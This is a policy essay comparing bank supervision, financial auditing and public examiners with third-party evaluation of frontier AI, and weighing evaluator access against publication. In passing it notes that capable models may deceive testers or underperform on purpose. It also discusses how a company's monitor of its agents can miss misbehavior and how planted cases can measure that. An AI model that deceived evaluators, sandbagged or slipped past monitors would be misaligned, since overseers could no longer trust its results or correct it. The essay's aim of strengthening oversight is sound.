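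Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, about three times as many as its peers. In its review that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's board and managers for failing to manage their risks. It also blamed its own supervisors for not fully appreciating how vulnerable the bank was and not doing enough to get the bank to fix the problems they found.

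A second review, by the consulting firm Starling, reached a similar conclusion about the supervisors. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) covers its preliminary findings, which Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced in September. The review found that by March 2022, a year before the collapse, supervisors knew or should have known that SVB had losses on its securities, relied heavily on uninsured deposits and was not ready to borrow from the Fed in an emergency. Some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain of being right, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide.

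The reviews disagree about other causes, including whether earlier deregulation was partly to blame for the delays. Readers can check the first review more easily than the second, even though it was less independent. Fed staff who had not directly supervised the bank wrote it in about six weeks, with full access to the supervisory record and internal messages, and permission to interview colleagues. The Federal Reserve (2023) released a wide range of normally confidential material with the report. Starling, an outside firm, wrote the second review, but the Fed has not released the full report. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators also questioned Starling's apparent ties to Randal Quarles, Bowman's predecessor in the role during the earlier deregulation. Starling's findings cleared him of causing the delays.

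The examiners could see the bank's problems and had the power to demand repairs, but nobody made sure that the repairs happened. Neither review suggests that lack of access was the main problem. The Fed now requires monthly reports through which examiners can take concerns directly to senior supervisors. It is also reorganizing supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader, because committees had delayed decisions, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). An AI law could go further and set a deadline for fixing each serious problem that examiners find. A developer that missed the deadline would have to stop using the model for the purpose in question unless regulators had a reason to let the problem continue.

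Examiners can also come under pressure from their own superiors. Under Bowman, the Fed has been reviewing old warnings and plans to drop those that don't concern immediate financial risks. Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reports that supervisors sidelined some examiners or took them off the job after banks complained to her. Bowman says examiners spent too much time on procedures and paperwork and too little on the risks that sink banks. She may have a point, since a long list of findings can obscure the urgent ones. But examiners who see colleagues sidelined may go easier on the next bank.

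METR's position at Anthropic is almost the reverse of a bank examiner's, because METR can publish its conclusions but can't order the company to change anything. If METR found the equivalent of 31 open problems, it could say so publicly, and that might put more pressure on Anthropic than a private warning did on Silicon Valley Bank. The banks' main argument for secrecy applies poorly to AI, because customers who stop using a chatbot don't make it more dangerous.

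### Enron and the inspection of auditors

A company whose shares trade publicly in the United States must publish accounts that follow common rules. It also pays an accounting firm to examine its books and give an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Brundage and colleagues compare a system card to the accounts, and a developer's safeguards and computing records to the internal controls that auditors test.

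The auditor offers "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of serious error or fraud. Many people mistake this for a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues note that audits have a weak record of catching deliberate deception.

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept off its books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had access to Enron's books, but Enron paid it about $27 million for consulting as well as $25 million for the audit. Andersen could end up auditing work it had helped design, and it risked losing both fees if it upset Enron. More access would not have removed these conflicts of interest. Accenture's role in Anthropic's evaluation program raises a similar concern.

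Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting that auditors could do for the companies they audited. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. The board's inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and judge whether the evidence supported the opinion. The board can discipline firms that fall short.

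There is some evidence that these inspections improve audits. Several countries refused to let the board's inspectors in, even though audit firms there had clients listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared these firms with foreign firms that the board could inspect. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that admit inspectors may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of inspection.

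The problems persist. Brundage and colleagues report that the board has repeatedly raised concerns in its inspections about lax attention to detail and about auditors who tick boxes and risk missing larger problems. This evidence is ambiguous because it shows that poor audits continued but also that the board was finding them. Companies still pay their own auditors.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a more thorough change in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted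 less. The researchers made several changes together, so the result doesn't show how much any one of them would achieve alone. It is still good evidence for proposals to stop AI developers from choosing and paying their evaluators, provided that somebody also rechecks the work.

A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgment about an AI model. Accountants have agreed on rules for what counts as revenue or debt, so Enron had to restate its past profits when its accounts proved wrong. AI developers have no comparable standard for claims such as OpenAI's statement that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk.

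Financial auditors examine a year that has already ended, so its transactions don't change while they work. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks of a change to the model or the software around it. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Someone would have to monitor the system continuously to know when that happened, which would make the work more like bank supervision than an annual audit.

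### Public examiners or private auditors

The older systems give their examiners different powers, and METR's position at Anthropic matches none of them.

| Examiner | Basis for access | What the examiner can do about a problem | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspectors | Treaty | Report it to the agency's board, which can refer the state to the Security Council | Member states, and often the public |
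| Federal Reserve examiners | Statute | Order the bank to fix it | The bank and its regulators |
| Financial auditors | Contract with the company, under a law that requires an audit | Refuse to approve the accounts | Anyone who reads the accounts |
| METR at Anthropic | Contract | Publish its conclusions | The public, apart from redactions |

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft and for cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could be catastrophic, claims were expensive to verify and the evidence was sensitive. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical AI tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public supervision could review a developer's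 governance and security and run black-box tests. A public body in the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees to do its part of the auditing.

Their study describes who does the auditing in each industry and doesn't measure how well it works. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, overseen by a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB. The government would have to approve the nonprofit's standards. They argue that private firms can pay higher salaries and expand faster, and that spreading authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. The treatment of bank examiners in 2026 lends some support to that last argument. But a private auditor that depends on a few large clients has the same problem Andersen had, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. If governments rely on private firms, having someone other than the developer assign the auditors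 matters more than having auditors who are private.

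## When access serves oversight better than transparency

Some questions about an AI company's accident call for a competent outsider with the power to examine the evidence and ask further questions, rather than for more transparency, which is what people usually demand. Similarly, posting every bank's loan files online would be a poor substitute for bank examiners. Most readers couldn't judge the files, customers would lose their privacy, and a bank with something to hide would leave it out.

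Anthropic's reviewers found three security incidents. Someone who could search the logs and ask engineers about unusual runs would have a chance of finding out whether the reviewers had missed a fourth, which a longer public statement would not have shown.

Developers should still publish what they safely can. Bommasani and colleagues count third-party evaluation as a way to increase transparency, along with whistleblower protections and public information. Using the word this broadly is harmless in a policy report, but a statute that only orders a company to be "transparent" may let it comply just by writing a document.

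### Why publication alone can't produce well-calibrated trust

Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone can't produce well-calibrated trust in frontier AI, where people trust a system about as much as it deserves. Many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential, and many need an expert to interpret them. Outsiders also have good reason to doubt companies that assess themselves, given how self-assessment has gone in other industries. A careless developer can therefore make claims that look much like a careful one's, and at lower cost, so buyers who can't tell the two apart may reward the careless one.

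Brundage and colleagues expect public information to become less adequate over time. Developers may use some dangerous systems only in-house, or offer versions with fewer guardrails to selected customers, and the public can't test either. Developers may also publish less about their safeguards as more criminals and governments misuse AI. When several models work on a problem together, it is harder to tell from the final answer how they reached it. More capable models may also deceive their testers or underperform on purpose.

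The confidentiality argument is the easiest to abuse, since the developer usually decides what is confidential. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies could and should publish more than they do. But even a developer that published everything it safely could would still have chosen which tests to run and which results to record, so readers would need someone else to check its work.

There is some evidence that testers with access find real problems. Before some models were released, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety issues that the developers then addressed. The public could not have found these issues because it did not yet have access to the models.

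### When to prefer access

Access is the better tool when publishing information would do harm. Courts have long dealt with this problem. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) gives the example of search warrants. A magistrate examines the police's reasons for a search in private, because a suspect who heard them could hide the evidence.

The need for expert interpretation is a weaker reason for access, since experts can also read what a developer publishes. It favors access when an expert has to ask how someone produced a result before she can interpret it. Cofone and Strandburg point out that judging an automated decision may take expertise in both data science and the relevant field. A statistician and a doctor examining the same medical tool would probably ask different questions, and a published report might not cover either set.

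A developer that decides what to publish can leave out whatever embarrasses it. For example, a company could run five safety tests and publish only the best result. The developer loses that choice when an outsider with access chooses which results and records to examine.

Examiners sometimes have to follow leads. A document covers only the questions its writers anticipated, but the Hugging Face investigators could go back with new ones.

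There may also be too many records to publish usefully. *After Disney sues Midjourney, Sarah Andersen seeks all datasets used by Midjourney* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025), a post about a copyright lawsuit, quotes a comparison of data on this scale to 20 million tall filing cabinets. AI agents can search that much data, but few members of the public could afford to use them for it.

### When to prefer publication

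Cofone and Strandburg call disclosure to the public the "gold standard". They base their argument on what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has its own interests. They treat companies that make important decisions about people as agents of the public, and argue that these companies may use secrecy for their own ends. An auditor who examines such a company for the public is also an agent and may have separate interests too. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore let only an oversight body see the information when publishing it would meaningfully undermine innovation or help people cheat the system, and would otherwise make it public. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants secrecy, which seems right.

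Publication is better when the dispute is about values. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk other people should bear. Kalkar and colleagues likewise want lawmakers, not evaluators, to decide which risks call for regulation.

People affected by a system may also know things that experts don't. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that nobody sees all of a complex AI system, and that users and outside researchers often notice behavior that may not appear in controlled tests. They can connect that behavior to the company's claims only if they can read the claims.

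If evaluators are few or depend on the developer, publication lets people who weren't hired as evaluators check the work. This is how an analyst found the gap in OpenAI's o1-preview tests.

Courts, buyers and voters need information too, since they can't act on what an evaluator must keep confidential. American car makers, for example, have to tell buyers how far a vehicle travels on a gallon of fuel. Cen and Alur note that the manufacturers verify these figures themselves and that the Environmental Protection Agency can audit them. Buyers can use the figure without testing an engine, and the manufacturer knows that the agency might check it.

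There is little to gain from withholding information that is harmless to release. Cofone and Strandburg suggest first requiring every company to make a set of harmless disclosures, then requiring more detail if those point to a problem. Access can be used at that later stage, or from the beginning if the harmless disclosures would reveal too little.

The two sets of conditions apply differently to four questions about AI systems.

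| Condition | Copyrighted works in training data | Help with biological weapons | A company's monitoring of its agents | Discrimination in a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Favors access** | | | | |
| Publication would do harm | For personal data and some trade secrets | Yes | Yes | For details that applicants could exploit |
| Evidence needs experts | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Somewhat |
| Company would choose what to show | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
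| Examination must follow leads | Rarely | Often | Yes | After a bad result |
| Records are too many to publish | Yes | Rarely | Yes | No |
| **Favors publication** | | | | |
| Dispute is about values | Yes | On how much risk to accept | Partly | Yes |
| Affected people hold knowledge | Authors know their own works | Rarely | Victims of break-ins do | Applicants do |
| Evaluators are few or dependent | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Often dependent |
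| Remedy needs courts, buyers or voters | Courts | Voters | Buyers and voters | Courts |
| Some information is harmless | Sources of the data | Test methods and failure rates | Incident counts and detection rates | Results by group |

In all four cases the company would choose what to show, so none of them can do without some outside check.

### Copyrighted works in training data

Under California's AB 2013, an illustrator who wonders whether Grok trained on her drawings can read a summary of the training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the summary may include a dataset's source and when xAI collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. xAI objects even to the summary, arguing that a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

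In March, a federal judge refused to block the law while xAI's case continues. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he found the company's trade secret claims "generalized" because it hadn't shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges at a November 18 appeal hearing also appeared skeptical of xAI's position. Even if xAI loses, the illustrator will have only a summary.

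A European case shows how hard it can be to argue about training without the data. Like Company, a press publisher, sued Google in Hungary over its Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advises the EU's Court of Justice that the questions about training are hypothetical, partly because nothing supports the assumption that the publisher's articles were used to train Gemini's models. The opinion, which doesn't bind the Court, accepts that the chatbot presumably used the articles to answer people's questions. A publisher can read a chatbot's answers, but it can't look through Google's training data.

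PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) summarizes an order of September 29 in a lawsuit by studios against Midjourney, an image generator. Midjourney must copy all the image and video data it used to train six models into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. It must also identify every place where it stored the data. A named person must swear that nothing was left out, and the studios can question that person under oath. These requirements address completeness, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to check. The storage is isolated from Midjourney, so the company presumably can't watch what the experts search for. In an earlier lawsuit against Anthropic, by contrast, the other side had to view the datasets at Anthropic.

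Access alone would not help most creators. An illustrator outside the case learns nothing from a copy that only the studios' side can open, and she can't afford lawyers like Disney's. Even with the whole dataset, an expert can't decide whether developers should have to pay for what is in it, because that is a question for courts and legislatures. Transparency alone would give the illustrator only a vague summary or, if the developer published everything, would spread copyrighted and personal material further.

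A public description of the sources would serve her better, along with a way to ask about her own work and independent experts who could check the answers against the full data. The TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2026, would provide part of this. Mondaq's *New House Bill On AI Transparency Aims To Pull Back The Curtain* explains that a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work could obtain a subpoena for records about that work, but not about the rest of the dataset. If the developer didn't comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. This would give developers a reason to comply, but the bill wouldn't by itself show whether a developer that denied using a work was telling the truth.

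### Help with biological weapons

Specialists need access when the most informative evidence about a model is too dangerous to publish. They have to test versions without safeguards, fine-tune them, and read the harmful answers they produce. They also need access to versions that the public never sees, including any with fewer guardrails that the developer offers to selected customers. A government body with security-cleared staff should receive their full report.

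The public should still get the test design, the failure rates and the level of risk at which the developer would withhold the model, because these details would help an attacker very little. The public also needs some proof that customers are using the model the specialists tested.

With transparency alone, readers get a phrase like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" and can't examine the answers behind it.

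A less obvious drawback of access alone is that outsiders can't challenge the findings or the decisions based on them. Suppose specialists find that a model gives useful help with one high-risk request in 200, and the developer considers this acceptable. The specialists may agree, but neither they nor the developer has the authority to accept the risk for everyone else. If the rate stays confidential, legislators can't object to it, and outside biologists can't point out that the test used the wrong kind of request.

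### A company's monitoring of its own agents

This is the strongest case for access, because a company's logs may cover millions of sessions and future models might train on any published list of what its monitor misses. The question also concerns the company's own practices, which Cen and Alur say black-box audits can't assess.

Suppose a company reports that its monitor caught 180 cases of misbehavior last year. That could be nearly all of the misbehavior or a small fraction of it. An evaluator with access to the monitor could have test agents misbehave on purpose 50 times and count how many cases it catches. If it catches 45, its detection rate is about 90%, and the 180 real cases suggest a total of around 200, with 20 missed. If it catches only nine, the total is probably closer to 1,000.

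This estimate works only if the planted cases resemble real ones. No published report could ensure that, so the evaluator would also have to read about past incidents, ask engineers which kinds worry them, and change the tests accordingly.

Transparency alone would give the public the figure of 180 but not show which total it implied. If oversight relied only on access, the company might receive a long list of weaknesses and fix few of them, as Silicon Valley Bank did with its 31 open findings. Evaluators inside the company may also overlook evidence that outsiders hold, as Hugging Face did after the break-in.

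A good arrangement would therefore give evaluators a legal right to choose which logs they read and which staff they interview. The company would have to report incidents to the authorities and to the victims. The public would learn how much of the agents' activity the monitor covers, roughly how often it catches planted misbehavior, and how many serious weaknesses remain unfixed after an agreed deadline. The evaluators would then return to test the fixes. Those who examined OpenAI's monitoring last summer have not yet done so.

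### Discrimination in a hiring tool

Oversight should rely mostly on publication for information about how a tool's decisions and errors are distributed across groups. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a company can publish this information safely. An applicant can't use an error rate to cheat, and a competitor can't use it to copy the tool.

Errors matter because a tool can select every group at the same rate and still treat one of them badly. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of each are qualified.

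| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 36 | 20 |
| Qualified but rejected | 4 | 20 |
| Unqualified but selected | 4 | 20 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 56 | 40 |

The tool selects 40 men and 40 women, so it scores a perfect 1.0 on the impact ratio, the measure New York City's audits use. An auditor who calculated only that ratio would miss that the tool rejects half of the qualified women but only a tenth of the qualified men.

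Error rates are harder to establish than selection rates, because an employer rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have done. Cofone and Strandburg want companies to estimate error rates by the best available methods and publish the methods too. In their view, a company that can't produce any estimate for a tool used in important decisions has failed a minimum standard. A strong disparity would create a presumption that the company must disclose more, but the company could rebut that presumption with a good explanation.

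At that point, an auditor with access could examine the training data and the weight the tool gives to each part of a CV. Applicants could exploit those weights if they knew them. Even before then, someone has to check that the published figures come from genuine records. With transparency alone, an employer can publish good results and avoid publishing bad ones by deciding that the tool falls outside the law, as some employers in New York may have done.

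When oversight relies on access alone, the people harmed may never find out, and so can't complain or sue. Amazon built a tool to screen CVs and found in testing that it systematically disadvantaged women. Amazon's staff had complete access to the tool, but the public learned of the problem from a Reuters report in 2018. Choosing which kinds of error to avoid is also partly a question of values. An employer may care most about avoiding unqualified hires, while applicants care about not being wrongly rejected, and an auditor has no authority to choose between them.

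### Closed circles and developers' agendas

One objection to relying on access is that it can replace public accountability with a closed circle of evaluators and developers. Kalkar and colleagues describe social ties between evaluators and developers' staff, and because of these ties, people in the circle may all be honest and still overlook the same things. A developer could also answer any awkward question by saying that independent experts have looked into it.

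Another concern is who sets the agenda. Kalkar and colleagues think that current American laws and bills focus evaluation mainly on catastrophic risk, and that this favors an agenda developers defined over harms that are already common. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of something like 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They warn that a system of evaluators built on such assumptions can look formally independent while "conducting evaluation largely on developers' terms". Embedded evaluators are especially exposed to this because their host's priorities shape what they can see and test.

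Taking part in a test doesn't give a participant control over what it examines. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which several countries' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. Adan and colleagues distinguish between authority over content, such as adding tasks to a test, and authority over the framework, such as deciding what counts as harm. METR's position at OpenAI is somewhat similar, since it designs its own experiments but only within one training run.

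When developers set the agenda, evaluators risk becoming very good at answering developers' questions while nobody learns how to answer questions from schools or hospitals. That agenda isn't necessarily bad, since biological weapons would deserve attention whoever had raised them.

Defenders of access can reply that evaluators must publish who chose the questions, what evidence they asked for and didn't get, what they couldn't assess, and what they concluded. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) explains why this could be enough in principle. The people entitled to see the information don't have to be the people entitled to impose a penalty, as long as a chain connects them. For example, an evaluator could see the logs, a regulator could act on the findings, and voters could judge the regulator.

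This reply answers much of the first objection. METR's statement that Anthropic's public report understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research gave readers a new reason for doubt. But an account published by a closed group of evaluators may contain mistakes they all share, so a second group should be able to re-examine the evidence. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger body of outside auditors with less access but more independence. The larger body is more likely to include someone who doesn't share the embedded evaluators' assumptions, so a developer shouldn't be able to offer one group as a substitute for the other.

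The reply is much weaker on who sets the agenda. Publishing the scope of an investigation shows readers which questions it left out, such as how well OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in, but doesn't get anyone to ask them. Adan and colleagues conclude that access must come with control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity. For frontier developers, this would mean letting someone other than the company add questions to an evaluation. A regulator could do so, or a law could reserve part of every assessment for questions from customers, legislators and people the system has harmed.
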